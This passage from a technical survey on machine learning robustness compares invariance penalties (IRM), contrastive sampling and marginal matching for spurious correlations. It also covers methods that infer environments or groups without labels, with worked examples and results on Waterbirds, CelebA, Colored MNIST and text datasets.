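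Class frequencies were also constant. When they differ between environments, as they can under subpopulation shift, IRM can penalize a core feature even though nothing about either class has changed. Suppose that a core feature is four times as common in waterbirds as in landbirds. If half the birds are waterbirds, a bird with this feature is a waterbird with probability 80%. If only a fifth are, the probability is 50%. Grunenwald and colleagues identify the same conflict for tasks in which the label causes the text. They also find that IRM systematically fails when the hidden variable's influence on the label varies between environments.

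The next experiment used a naturally occurring correlation between gender and profession in 397,000 online biographies. The classifier had to distinguish a typically male profession from a typically female one. Gender matched the stereotype in 99% of one training environment and 80% of the other, and the relation was reversed at test time. Across ten pairs of professions, average accuracy rose from 43% with ERM to 79% with IRMv1. The gain was larger for similar professions (44 points) than for dissimilar ones (27 points), mainly because ERM relied more on gender when the professions were hard to tell apart. For attorneys and paralegals, even IRMv1 reached only 47%, which is below chance.

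The benefit was much smaller when the shortcut carried meaning of its own. In film reviews, the researchers inserted the name Morgan Freeman mostly into positive reviews and Adam Sandler mostly into negative ones. ERM's accuracy was 87.0% when the name agreed with the review and 57.4% when it disagreed. IRMv1 with $\lambda = 100$ narrowed the gap, scoring 72.6% and 67.1%, but accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 75.9% to 71.6%. Its accuracy over all test conditions was 70.4%, compared with 73.9% for ERM. With $\lambda = 10$, overall accuracy was 74.5%, slightly above ERM, but the model remained much more sensitive to the names than with $\lambda = 100$.

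## The different independence conditions the two approaches enforce

Contrastive sampling and invariance penalties both aim to make a model ignore the spurious attribute, but they enforce different kinds of independence. A core feature can satisfy one condition and violate another, so a penalty can discourage a model from using that feature.

### Three conditions

Let $Y$ be the label, $Z$ the representation, $E$ the environment and $A$ the spurious attribute. The symbol $\perp$ means "is independent of", and a vertical bar means "given".

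- *IRM's condition*, $Y \perp E \mid Z$: examples with the same representation have the same label frequencies in every environment.
- *Marginal matching*, $Z \perp E$: the representations have the same distribution in every environment. DANN and the form of MMD that ignores labels enforce this.
- *Class-conditional matching*, $Z \perp A \mid Y$: within each class, the representations have the same distribution for every value of the attribute. Contrastive sampling pushes towards this, because it pulls together examples that share a class and differ in the attribute.

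Class-conditional matching affects worst-group accuracy most directly, because it gives all groups within a class the same error rate. IRM's condition concerns the model's confidence, and if it holds, a predicted probability of 80% can be correct in every environment at once. Marginal matching makes the model predict each class at the same rate across environments, which is right only if that class is equally common in all of them.

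Class-conditional matching leaves some information about the attribute in the representation. In CelebA, 94% of people with blond hair are women. Based on the group sizes, a representation that contained only hair colour would still carry about 0.06 units of information about gender. Zhang and colleagues measured 0.145 for CNC on this dataset. If the test images have similar proportions, a good part of that figure would remain even with perfect class-conditional matching.

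### One bird dataset, two choices of environment

Suppose that waterbirds and landbirds are equally common and that the background matches the class in 95% of images. The model should use the shape signal, which identifies the bird correctly 90% of the time regardless of the background.

First let each background be an environment. Bayes' theorem gives the odds that a bird is a waterbird when the shape signal indicates one:

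$$\frac{P(\text{waterbird} \mid \text{shape}, e)}{P(\text{landbird} \mid \text{shape}, e)} = \frac{P(\text{shape} \mid \text{waterbird})}{P(\text{shape} \mid \text{landbird})} \cdot \frac{P(\text{waterbird} \mid e)}{P(\text{landbird} \mid e)} .$$

The first factor is $0.9/0.1 = 9$ on both backgrounds. The second is 19 on water and 1/19 on land. Multiplying them gives odds of 171 on water and 0.47 on land, or probabilities of 0.994 and 0.321. Because these probabilities differ, shape violates IRM's condition. This is an extreme case of the conflict between IRM and unequal class frequencies.

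Now let the environments be two places where the background matches the class in 90% of images in one and 80% in the other. Both classes are equally common in each place, so the second factor is 1 and the probability is 0.9 in both. The table compares the two choices. Each pair of numbers gives the values in the two environments, and the last column applies class-conditional matching to environments.

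| Environments | Feature | Probability of waterbird, given that the feature indicates one | How often the feature indicates a waterbird | How often it does so for actual waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water, land | Shape | 0.994, 0.321 | 0.86, 0.14 | 0.9, 0.9 |
| Water, land | Background | 0.95, no such images | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 90% place, 80% place | Shape | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.9, 0.9 |
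| 90% place, 80% place | Background | 0.9, 0.8 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.9, 0.8 |

With backgrounds as environments, shape violates IRM's condition, while background satisfies it because each background occurs in only one environment, which leaves nothing to compare. A representation that contains both features satisfies the condition for the same reason and has the lowest loss, so IRM selects it. This gives the same classifier as ordinary training. On water, the classifier gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.994 if the bird has a waterbird's shape and 0.679 if it does not. On land, the probabilities are 0.321 and 0.006. The classifier's decision therefore always follows the background, even though the IRM penalty is zero.

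With the two places as environments, shape satisfies IRM's condition and the background does not. The features and the method are the same in both cases, so whether IRM can work depends on the choice of environments. Both features still satisfy marginal matching, as on Colored MNIST.

Arjovsky and colleagues warn that two random subsets of a dataset do not differ enough to expose a shortcut, and that splitting the data by an arbitrary variable can create new spurious correlations and destroy the invariance that IRM needs. *Active Learning of Robust Models* by Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues (2026) uses a better split for Waterbirds, with birds in their natural habitat in one environment and birds outside it in the other. Waterbirds make up about 23% of the training images in each environment. If the data were split by background instead, waterbirds would make up about 85% of the images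 on water and under 2% of those on land.

Developers seldom know which images show a bird outside its habitat, but they may know which camera took each image or which country it came from. Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues point out that such records are only a rough substitute. Photographs from Spain and Portugal may contain the same mix of birds and habitats, in which case comparing the two countries would not reveal that a model identifies birds by their habitat.

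### Environments that contain only one class

If IRM used group DRO's four groups, the combinations of bird and background, as its environments, each environment would contain only one class. The probability of "waterbird" would be 1 in the waterbird environments and 0 in the landbird environments, whatever the representation. IRM's condition would then hold only if no value of the representation occurred in both classes.

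The shape signal fails this condition because it is wrong 10% of the time. A representation that gives every image the same vector also fails, because the best constant prediction differs between the groups. No representation satisfies the condition if the features leave any doubt about the class. When a network can separate the training images perfectly, any representation that separates them satisfies the condition, whatever features it uses.

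IRMv1, the practical penalty, can do better here than the exact condition because it measures only how well the model's overall confidence suits each environment. Shape gives the right label for 90% of the images in each of the four groups, so a shape-only model that is 90% confident has zero penalty. A background-only model is always right in two groups and always wrong in the other two, so its penalty is positive.

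This success depends on the symmetry between the classes. Suppose the shape signal is right for 95% of waterbirds and 85% of landbirds. A shape-only model that predicts the correct probabilities then has a gradient of −0.105 in the waterbird groups and +0.105 in the landbird groups. A large penalty weight would push the model away from those probabilities. Class-conditional matching does not have this problem with single-class groups, because it compares only groups of the same class.

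### When the mix of cases differs within a class

Some useful features satisfy IRM's condition but violate class-conditional matching. Suppose two hospitals see patients with severe or mild symptoms. In both, 90% of patients with severe symptoms and 30% of those with mild symptoms have a certain disease.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with severe symptoms | 400 (360 have the disease) | 100 (90 have the disease) |
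| Patients with mild symptoms | 300 (90 have the disease) | 700 (210 have the disease) |
| Share of patients with the disease whose symptoms are severe | 80% | 30% |

Severity satisfies IRM's condition because it relates to the diagnosis in the same way in both hospitals. But it violates class-conditional matching with the hospital as the attribute, because patients with the disease are mostly severe cases in hospital A and mostly mild cases in hospital B. Contrastive sampling would choose positives with the same diagnosis from the other hospital, so it would often pull a severe case from hospital A towards a mild case from hospital B, and the encoder would learn to ignore severity.

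If severity is the only available feature, this removes everything the classifier could use. A classifier that predicts the disease for severe cases and no disease for mild ones is right for 77% of the 1,500 patients. Without severity, it can be right for only 50%. Accuracy falls less if other features also identify the disease. A developer who knew that hospital B would change how it records symptoms might prefer not to use severity.

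### How the causal direction determines the condition

Whether the attribute should be independent of the representation overall or only within each class depends on what causes what, as Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) argue in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*. They start from a test on single examples. Let $X(a)$ be the input that would have occurred if the attribute had been $a$ and nothing else had changed. A predictor $f$ is *counterfactually invariant* if

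$$f(X(a)) = f(X(a')) \quad \text{for all } a, a'.$$

For example, the prediction for a film review should stay the same if the film had belonged to another genre. Developers seldom have both versions of a review, so Veitch and colleagues ask what ordinary data would look like if a predictor met this requirement. The answer differs between two kinds of problem.

In an *anti-causal* problem, the label causes the input. A critic's opinion of a film determines both the star rating and the words of the review. Genre also affects the words, and it may correlate with the rating because fans of romantic comedies rate more generously than fans of horror. The parts of the text that genre does not affect depend only on the opinion. Once the rating is known, genre therefore provides no further information about them, and a counterfactually invariant predictor satisfies

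$$f(X) \perp A \mid Y .$$

This is class-conditional matching applied to predictions.

In a *causal* problem, the input causes the label. Readers look at a product review and vote on whether it is helpful, and the attribute is whether the review is positive or negative. Suppose that books get more positive reviews and that their buyers also cast more helpful votes. The type of product is then a confounder. It does not affect how clearly someone writes, so clarity is independent of the attribute overall, and a counterfactually invariant predictor satisfies

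$$f(X) \perp A .$$

Class-conditional matching would be a mistake here. An unclear review with many votes is probably a book review, and so probably positive. Clarity and positivity are therefore related among reviews with many votes, although neither affects the other. A class-conditional penalty would penalise the model for using clarity.

A correlation can also come from selection. If a dataset contains only films with at least 100 reviews, and horror films get that many only when they are excellent, horror will correlate with high ratings in that dataset. In a causal problem with selection and no confounder, the correct condition is again class-conditional matching, provided that the attribute's link with the label is purely spurious.

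Researchers disagree about the causal direction in image classification, and Arjovsky and colleagues present both views in a dialogue at the end of their paper. Classifying handwritten digits is anti-causal if the digit in the writer's mind produces the pixels, but causal if the label records what a human annotator saw in them. The direction matters less for Waterbirds. Sagawa and colleagues combined birds and backgrounds in unequal proportions, which made background correlate with class and has the same effect as selection. Class-conditional matching is then appropriate in either direction.

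Neither independence condition guarantees counterfactual invariance, because both concern whole distributions. A predictor can satisfy them while its predictions for individual examples still change with the attribute. Veitch and colleagues also assume that no common cause links the attribute to the parts of the input it does not affect. The hospital example breaks this assumption if sicker patients tend to choose hospital A, since severity is then correlated with the hospital but not caused by it. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that their penalties discard more information than necessary in such cases.

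Even when the assumptions hold, counterfactual invariance can reduce accuracy. For example, enthusiastic reviewers may write longer, more detailed reviews, which are more helpful. An invariant predictor has to ignore this added detail because it depends on the reviewer's enthusiasm, even if the detail would predict helpfulness in every dataset. The invariant predictor is the safest choice against changes in the spurious correlation only when the parts of the input it ignores add nothing useful.

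Veitch and colleagues found experimental support for the distinction. They trained the language model BERT with either a marginal or a class-conditional MMD penalty, and first tested an artificial shortcut in clothing reviews. They attached extra letters to common words such as "the" so that the marking correlated with the review score, then switched the marking to see whether the prediction changed. This is an anti-causal problem. The class-conditional penalty reduced the share of changed predictions to 1.4%. The marginal penalty reduced it to 2.8% at best, and strong versions lowered accuracy badly.

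Veitch and colleagues next used the sentiment of real reviews as the attribute and swapped positive adjectives for negative ones. In an anti-causal task, predicting whether a product belonged to the clothing category, the marginal penalty made the model more sensitive to the swap. In a causal task, predicting helpfulness, the marginal penalty gave the best accuracy when the correlation between sentiment and helpfulness changed. They had created that correlation by requiring different numbers of votes for positive and negative reviews, so the result confirms the theory in a setting designed to satisfy its assumptions.

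In MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, annotators wrote the second sentence to fit a given label, so the problem is anti-causal. The class-conditional penalty greatly improved worst-group accuracy and slightly lowered overall accuracy, while the marginal penalty brought no improvement. When the class-conditional penalty was too strong, the model gave every pair the same label, and its worst-group accuracy fell to zero.

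### A lower bound on error when label proportions differ

A further problem with marginal matching is that it forces errors when class proportions differ between environments. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) prove this in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* for a model that learns from labelled data in a source domain and unlabelled data in a target domain.

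With two classes and perfectly matched features, a short argument shows why. The classifier receives the same distribution of representations in both domains, so it predicts "waterbird" for the same share $q$ of images in both. If the true share is $p_S$ in the source and $p_T$ in the target, the error rates are at least $|q - p_S|$ and $|q - p_T|$. Therefore

$$\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_T \ \ge\ |p_S - p_T| .$$

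If the two backgrounds in the bird example are the domains, the shares are 95% and 5%, so the classifier's error rates on the two backgrounds add up to at least 0.9, an average of at least 45%. This may help explain why domain-adversarial training did worse than ordinary training on Waterbirds when Zhang and colleagues used the guessed background as the domain.

The theorem of Zhao and colleagues also covers imperfect matching. It uses the *Jensen–Shannon distance* $d_{JS}$, a measure of the difference between two distributions that runs from 0 to 1. If the label distributions differ at least as much as the feature distributions do, then

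$$\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_T \ \ge\ \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(d_{JS}(Y_S, Y_T) - d_{JS}(Z_S, Z_T)\Big)^2 .$$

The proof uses the same reasoning. Predictions cannot differ more between domains than the representations they come from, so if the labels differ more than that, some predictions must be wrong. For perfectly matched features in the bird example, the formula gives a minimum of 0.36, well below the 0.9 from the direct argument. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that methods which match features and minimize source error are "fundamentally flawed" when label distributions differ.

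Marginal matching can fail even when the domains have equal label proportions. Zhao and colleagues construct two such domains, on which one classifier makes no errors. They then construct a representation that has the same distribution in both domains, but in which the same value corresponds to opposite labels in the two domains. Any classifier that uses this representation has error rates on the two domains that add up to 1. The same failure would occur with a representation that records only whether a bird matches its background. If both classes are equally common on both backgrounds, this feature has the same distribution on each, but a match means a waterbird on water and a landbird on land.

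Zhao and colleagues trained DANN on three collections of digits with different label proportions. Accuracy on the target collection rose within the first ten iterations and then gradually fell, while accuracy on the source training data kept rising. This fits the theorem, although the collections also differ in other ways, such as the style of the digits.

### How balancing brings the conditions together

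The three conditions conflict in the bird example because the class proportions differ between the backgrounds. The joint distribution of label and representation in an environment splits into factors in two ways:

$$P(y, z \mid e) \;=\; P(y \mid e)\,P(z \mid y, e) \;=\; P(z \mid e)\,P(y \mid z, e) .$$

If the classes have the same proportions in every environment and class-conditional matching holds, neither factor in the first product depends on $e$. The joint distribution is then the same across environments, so marginal matching and IRM's condition also hold.

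Reweighting can produce these equal proportions. Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?*, multiply the loss on each example in group $g$ by

$$w_g(y) = \frac{P(y)}{P(y \mid g)} ,$$

where a group may be any subset of the data, such as all images with one background. In the bird example, the weight is 0.53 for an image whose background matches the bird and 10 for one whose background does not. After weighting, half the birds on each background are waterbirds. The shape signal then indicates a waterbird with probability 0.9 on both backgrounds, and it satisfies all three conditions. CNC's balanced batches have the same effect.

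Chen and colleagues prove that this balance is necessary when the groups depend only on the spurious feature and the label. If the label proportions differ between groups, a predictor that satisfies IRM's condition cannot also satisfy class-conditional matching. This conflict follows from the formula for the odds, except when a feature determines the class with certainty. The odds are then zero or infinity, and no change in proportions can alter them. The conflict therefore shrinks as the core feature gets more reliable. If the shape signal were right 99.9% of the time, a bird on land that looked like a waterbird would be a waterbird with probability 0.98, instead of 0.32.

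One experiment tested the effect of balance using images of digits with two shortcuts, a colour that is wrong for 10% of the training labels and a black patch whose position is wrong for 30%. Neither shortcut is informative at test time. Each group contained images for which the two shortcuts together made the same prediction. With correct weights, IRM reached a test accuracy of 70.2%, where the best possible is 75%. Deliberately underestimating the share of one class by a sixth reduced accuracy to 65.4%, and underestimating it by half reduced accuracy to 59.4%. Ordinary training reached 54.5%. All these figures come from models whose settings were chosen using data from the test distribution.

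Part of the benefit probably comes from the weights alone, because a shortcut that no longer predicts the label in the weighted data also stops lowering the average loss. Another test also suggests this. Removing the weights from a version with estimated groups reduced IRM's accuracy from 67.5% to 53.5%. It also reduced the accuracy of a class-conditional MMD penalty, which should not need balanced labels, from 67.5% to 54.5%. But a second class-conditional penalty lost less than a percentage point, so the weights matter more for some methods than for others.

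Balancing the labels can also do harm. In the hospital example, severe symptoms indicate the disease with probability 90% in both hospitals. If a developer reweights the patients so that half of those in each hospital have the disease, the probability becomes 83% in hospital A and 94% in hospital B. This makes a stable feature unstable, so IRM would now penalize it. Reweighting works here if it gives both hospitals the same share of patients with severe symptoms. If that share is half, 60% of the patients in each hospital have the disease, and 75% of those have severe symptoms, so all three conditions hold. To choose these weights, the developer must already know that severity is the feature to preserve.

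## Forming groups or environments without group labels

Training sets rarely label the spurious attributes that contrastive sampling needs or the environments that invariance penalties need. Most methods therefore infer these labels from an ordinary ERM model, assuming it has learned to rely on the spurious attributes.

### A first model as a stand-in for the attribute

The usual procedure has four steps.

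1. Train an ERM model on the class labels, and limit it by stopping early or by strongly penalizing large parameters.
2. Run it on the training set. For each example, record the predicted class, whether the prediction is wrong, or the vector before the final layer.
3. Turn this record into a guess about the attribute. A prediction can stand for an attribute value, as in CNC, and an error can mark an image on which the shortcut fails, as in JTT. A cluster of similar vectors can also stand for one attribute value.
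4. Train a second model that uses these guesses in place of attribute labels.

With two classes and known true labels, the first model's predictions and errors carry the same information. If CNC's anchor is a correctly classified waterbird, its positives are the misclassified waterbirds and its negatives are the misclassified landbirds. If the first model memorized every training label, it would make no errors, and CNC would find no positives or negatives. The first model must therefore be limited, as in JTT.

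Overall accuracy is a poor measure of the quality of the guesses. Zhang and colleagues' first model identified the attribute correctly for 94.7% of images on Waterbirds and 84.0% on CelebA. Copying the class label would be right for 95% of the Waterbirds training images, but it would be useless because it would be wrong on every minority image. On CelebA, copying the label (taking "blond" to mean a woman) would be right for only about 55%, so the 84.0% shows that the guesses followed gender more closely than hair colour. Zhang and colleagues got better results by clustering the first model's vectors than by using its predicted classes.

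Using the true attributes instead of imperfect guesses raised CNC's worst-group accuracy by only 1.6 points on Waterbirds, to 90.1%, and 0.4 points on CelebA, to 89.2%.

Zhang and colleagues also deliberately added errors to the first-stage predictions. They gave CNC and JTT the true colours of Colored MNIST as predictions, then replaced each colour at random with probability $p$. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

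| Noise probability $p$ | JTT | CNC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.4% | 80.6% |
| 0.01 | 70.2% | 76.5% |
| 0.1 | 53.8% | 61.3% |
| 0.25 | 43.6% | 53.2% |

CNC is ahead at every noise level, although the standard deviations range from about two to seven points. Even 1% noise is noticeably harmful because only 0.5% of the training images have a colour that conflicts with their class. If the replacement can be any of the five colours, 1% noise gives about 0.8% of the images a false colour, so most of the apparent conflicts are false. JTT gives extra weight to all the apparent conflicts, including the false ones. In CNC, the false conflicts bring back comparisons in which the positive really has the anchor's colour and the negative does not, so colour again helps to tell them apart. Random noise only roughly models the mistakes of a real first stage, which tend to fall on particular kinds of images.

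### Sampling by cluster

Developers often have only a finished model that fits its training data almost perfectly. *Out of Spuriousity* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2024) introduces PRUSC for this case. PRUSC divides the vectors that enter the model's final layer into eight clusters with *k-means*, an algorithm that assigns each vector to the nearest of $k$ centres. For each anchor, positives are examples of the same class from other clusters, and negatives are examples of any class from the same cluster. Some negatives therefore belong to the anchor's class, as in the CNC variant that did poorly on CelebA.

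The clusters reflect the attribute. On CelebA, 97.3% of images matched the most common gender in their cluster, and 97.0% matched its most common hair colour. But blond men make up under 1% of the training images, so they could all be among the exceptions. If at least 90% of a cluster belongs to one class, PRUSC treats the cluster's members from other classes as hard cases. It puts them in a class-balanced subset of about a tenth of the training data, and fills the rest evenly from the clusters.

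PRUSC then learns which of the network's weights to keep, using a classification loss, a penalty on the number of weights and the contrastive loss. It keeps about half of them and fine-tunes the smaller network on the same data subset. Worst-group accuracy rose from 49.7% to 89.7% on CelebA and from 74.9% to 82.5% on Waterbirds, without group labels even for validation.

Refitting only the final layer on the same subset gave 67.7% and 75.5%. The choice of examples therefore explains part of the gain on CelebA and hardly any on Waterbirds. The rest comes from the contrastive loss, the removal of weights and the fine-tuning combined. A method that also removes weights but relies on misclassified examples did worse on both datasets, scoring 73.2% and 66.4%. Le and colleagues had to run this method on earlier versions of the network because the finished one made too few errors.

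### Sampling by learning speed

Self-supervised training has no class predictions that could be wrong, so Zhu and colleagues use learning speed instead. They measure how similar the encoder's vectors are for two altered copies of the same image, and average this similarity over past passes through the data. Images that conflict with the spurious correlation reach a high similarity more slowly. After a warm-up period, image $i$ with average similarity $s_i$ gets the sampling weight

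$$w_i = \max\big(0,\; s^* - \gamma\,(s_i - s^*)\big),$$

where $s^*$ is a low percentile of all the similarities and $\gamma$ is a constant, usually above 1. With $s^* = 0.6$ and $\gamma = 2$, for example, a similarity of 0.5 gives a weight of 0.8, a similarity of 0.8 gives 0.2, and anything from 0.9 upwards gives zero.

On CelebA, this rule gave blond men higher sampling probabilities than blond women, but the benefit was modest. A linear classifier on the resulting vectors found 38.9% of the blond men, compared with 37.2% after ordinary sampling. In a version of CIFAR-10 where the type of image noise matches the object class in 95% of training images, accuracy rose from 44.1% to 48.0%. When the noise matched the class in 99.5% of training images, accuracy rose only from 23.0% to 24.2%. Slow learning can have other causes, such as a blurred or unusual image, and the rule samples those images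 more often too.

### Searching for environments

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (EIIL), use the first model to construct environments for an invariance penalty. They freeze this model, $\tilde\Phi$, and give each of the $N$ training examples a probability $q_i(e)$ of belonging to environment $e$, with two environments in total. They then look for the probabilities that violate IRM's condition most, as measured by the IRMv1 gradient:

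$$\max_{q}\ \sum_{e}\ \Big\lVert \nabla_{w|w=1}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i(e)\;\ell\big(w\cdot\tilde\Phi(x_i),\,y_i\big)\Big\rVert .$$

Finally, they train a new model from scratch with IRM or group DRO on the environments they found.

For two classes and logistic loss, the best split puts all the correctly classified examples in one environment and all the misclassified ones in the other. Raising the model's confidence lowers the loss on correctly classified examples and raises it on misclassified ones, so their gradients have opposite signs and cancel when they are in the same environment. JTT uses the same information.

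Splitting Colored MNIST by the errors of a colour-only model makes colour look far less stable than the original environments do. In the original environments, colour matches the label in 80% and 90% of cases, and the model's gradients are ±0.087. After the split, the rates are 100% and 0%, the gradients are −0.26 and +1.47, and the summed penalty is about 150 times as large.

Creager and colleagues prove that if the first model uses only the spurious feature, splitting the data by whether this feature agrees with the label violates IRM's condition as much as possible. Other splits can violate the exact condition just as much, such as putting each class in its own environment, which would make IRM unusable. The gradient objective tends not to produce that split, because each environment would then contain both correct and incorrect predictions, whose gradients partly cancel.

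*Predictive group invariance* (PGI), from *Systematic Generalisation with Group Invariant Predictions* (Ahmed, Bengio and colleagues, 2021), uses the same split as EIIL but a different penalty. It penalises differences between the two groups' predicted probability distributions for examples of the same class, measured by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. Like contrastive sampling, PGI matches the groups within each class, but it matches predictions instead of representations. In tests on three synthetic datasets, Ahmed and colleagues found that PGI improved on ERM even when they had no validation data with the correlation changed.

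Their method needs minority examples in which the majority's attributes appear with other classes. If every red digit in the training data is a 2, for example, the model cannot learn from the data to ignore red. CNC has the same limitation, because it would find no negatives of the same colour for a red anchor. Le and colleagues tested PRUSC on skin-lesion images with this problem, where nearly half of the benign cases include a coloured patch and none of the cancerous ones do.

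### Two criteria for a usable split

Chen and colleagues give two conditions that inferred groups must meet before an invariance penalty can remove spurious features. The first is *falsity exposure*. Let $h$ be any quantity computed from the spurious features alone. The groups expose every false clue if

$$P(Y \mid h, g) = P(Y \mid h, g') \ \text{ for all groups } g, g' \quad \text{implies} \quad P(Y \mid h) = P(Y).$$

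Any spurious clue that helps predict the label must not have the same relation to it in every group. Otherwise, the best predictor that satisfies IRM's condition uses the clue alongside the core features, and will fail when the clue's relation to the label changes.

The second condition is the label balance discussed above, which requires the classes to have the same proportions in every group. EIIL's split meets both conditions on Colored MNIST, where the classes are equally common and colour is equally reliable for both, but it does not meet them in general. On MultiNLI, Chen and colleagues found 2.87 examples of one label for every example of another in the first inferred group, and 0.17 in the second. If a core feature were four times as common with the first label, an example with that feature would have that label with probability 92% in the first group and 40% in the second, so IRM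 would penalize the feature.

Even a perfect split can produce groups with different label proportions. Splitting CelebA exactly by whether a person's gender fits the stereotype for their hair colour would give one group, those who fit, that is about 25% blond and another that is only 2% blond. Reweighting the labels within each group can correct this.

Contrastive sampling depends on the first criterion as much as invariance penalties do. If the guessed attribute leaves out a spurious clue, the sampled pairs do nothing to stop the encoder from using it. Label balance matters less, because the positives always share the anchor's class. Label balance still affects the classification loss that CNC adds, but CNC's batches already largely balance the classes.

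### Why mixed data cannot identify the environments

No algorithm can find the right environments from inputs and labels alone, as Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove with an example. Suppose two binary features predict a binary label. In the pooled data, $X_1$ matches the label 75% of the time and $X_2$ matches it 85% of the time, independently of each other once the label is known. Two different processes, each with two equally large environments, could have produced these data:

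- $X_1$ determines the label with 75% reliability in both environments, and $X_2$ is a spurious feature that matches the label 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other.
- $X_2$ determines the label with 85% reliability in both environments, and $X_1$ is a spurious feature that matches the label 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other.

The pooled distribution is identical in both cases, so an algorithm that receives only pooled data must treat them alike, even though the model should use $X_1$ in the first case and $X_2$ in the second. Lin and colleagues show that for any such pooled distribution, another process yields the same data but has different invariant features.

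They tested the consequences on Colored MNIST and a reversed version called MCOLOR, where colour is the stable feature and digit shape the spurious one. In the test data for both, the spurious feature matched the label only 10% of the time. The table gives test accuracy. LfF (Learning from Failure) concentrates on examples that a shallow network gets wrong.

| Method | Has environment labels | Colored MNIST | MCOLOR |
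|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| LfF | no | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | no | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| ERM on the stable feature only | no | 72.1% | 85.0% |

EIIL succeeds on Colored MNIST and fails badly on MCOLOR, because in both cases it discards the colour that the first model relied on. Only IRM, which was given the true environments, does well on both.

The result applies equally to contrastive sampling. If the first model relied on colour on MCOLOR, CNC would pull together digits of different colours and so discard colour, the stable feature. These methods work on the usual benchmarks because the feature that an ERM model learns most readily there happens to be the spurious one.

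Lin and colleagues suggest using additional information that often comes with the data, such as the time or place of a recording. Their method, ZIN, learns a function $\rho$ that assigns each example to one of $K$ environments on the basis of this information alone. Its objective is

$$\min_{\omega,\Phi}\ \max_{\rho,\,\omega_1,\dots,\omega_K}\ R(\omega,\Phi) + \lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[R_k(\omega,\Phi) - R_k(\omega_k,\Phi)\big],$$

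where $R$ is the average loss, $R_k$ is the loss in environment $k$, $\omega$ is the shared classifier and $\omega_k$ is a classifier trained for environment $k$ only. If a separate classifier does better than the shared one, the representation $\Phi$ contains something unstable, and the penalty is positive. The assignment $\rho$ searches for environments that make this penalty large. Since $\rho$ does not depend on the first model's errors, ZIN need not treat whatever an ERM model learns first as spurious. But the additional information must actually relate to changes in the spurious feature. In the authors' experiments, ZIN performed about as well as IRM with the true environments.

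### ProME

*ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, August 2026) builds its environments from the model it is training instead of from a separate first model.

1. Train the encoder briefly with ERM. Each class has a *prototype*, the average of its vectors scaled to length one, and the model predicts the class whose prototype is most similar to the image's vector.
2. For each training example, compute the *margin*, which is its similarity to the prototype of its own class minus its similarity to the other prototype.
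3. Split the training set at the median margin into two environments of equal size.
4. Continue training with the IRMv1 and V-REx penalties across these environments, and save several versions of the encoder.
5. Freeze each saved encoder and fit a new linear classifier to it on validation data with group labels, giving every group equal weight. Keep the combination with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation data.

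A median split never leaves an environment empty, whereas a split by errors does if the model classifies every training image correctly. But the contrast between the environments is weak when the minority is small. Only 5% of the Waterbirds training images have a mismatched background, so such images can make up at most about 10% of the low-margin half. Wang and colleagues report 68%, which is impossible for the training split and presumably comes from the test images in their plot. Their training-set measurements imply that about 95% of the mismatched images fall in the low-margin half, so the background matches the bird in about 90% of that half and nearly 100% of the other.

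They also bound the worst-group loss, but the bound is nearly vacuous for a rare group because it requires each true group to resemble one of the two environments. For example, the 56 waterbirds on land make up at most 2.3% of the low-margin half.

ProME reached a worst-group accuracy of 93.1% on Waterbirds, 89.3% on CelebA and 78.7% on CivilComments. Its average of 87.0% is 3.1 points higher than that of the best earlier method that also fits a classifier with validation group labels, and most of this lead comes from CivilComments. *Deep feature reweighting* (DFR), which refits the final layer of an ERM encoder on group-balanced data, had already reached 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA. The comparison is rough because Wang and colleagues took the other methods' results from publications with different training set-ups.

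The ablations on Waterbirds suggest that the inferred environments contribute little to the final result. The table shows worst-group accuracy before and after step 5.

| Variant | Before refitting | After refitting |
|---|---|---|
| Margins from the model in training | 78.9% | 90.3% |
| Split by loss instead of margin | 81.2% | 91.6% |
| No invariance penalty | 73.0% | 90.7% |
| Margins from a separate, frozen model | 69.0% | 90.6% |

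Removing the penalty lowered the score by six points before refitting and made no difference afterwards. The differences in the last column are within about one standard deviation. In this test, refitting the classifier with group labels compensated for leaving out the environments and the penalty.

### When the first model misses the attribute or two attributes compete

If the first model relies on the core feature instead of the spurious one, its errors no longer identify the minority groups. A model that classifies birds by shape, for example, would mostly misclassify birds whose shape is unusual for their class, on either background. EIIL would put these birds in a separate environment. Shape would then appear to match the label in one environment and contradict it in the other, so the invariance penalty would discourage the use of shape. CNC would also penalize an encoder for using shape,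 because it would pull typical waterbirds towards waterbirds that look like landbirds and push them away from landbirds that look like waterbirds.

In practice, a first model often uses both features. Creager and colleagues found that EIIL still produced useful environments on Waterbirds when this happened, but their proof does not cover this case.

Two competing attributes cause problems even if the first model learns both. In the digit images that Chen and colleagues used, colour matches the label in 90% of the training images and the position of a black patch matches it in 70%. A model that combines these clues follows colour whenever they disagree, because colour is more reliable, so it misclassifies the images whose colour doesn't match the label. If the two clues are independent within each class, the patch matches the label in 70% of both the correctly classified and the misclassified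 images. The patch therefore appears stable across the two groups, and IRM keeps it. Chen and colleagues prove that this happens whenever two such binary attributes differ in reliability.

Contrastive sampling based on the same predictions also leaves the patch useful to an encoder. CNC would choose positives with a different colour and negatives with the same colour, but the position of the patch would vary as before. If the classes were equally common, the patch would help in 37% of comparisons, mislead in 21% and make no difference in the rest, so an encoder could still lower its loss by using it.

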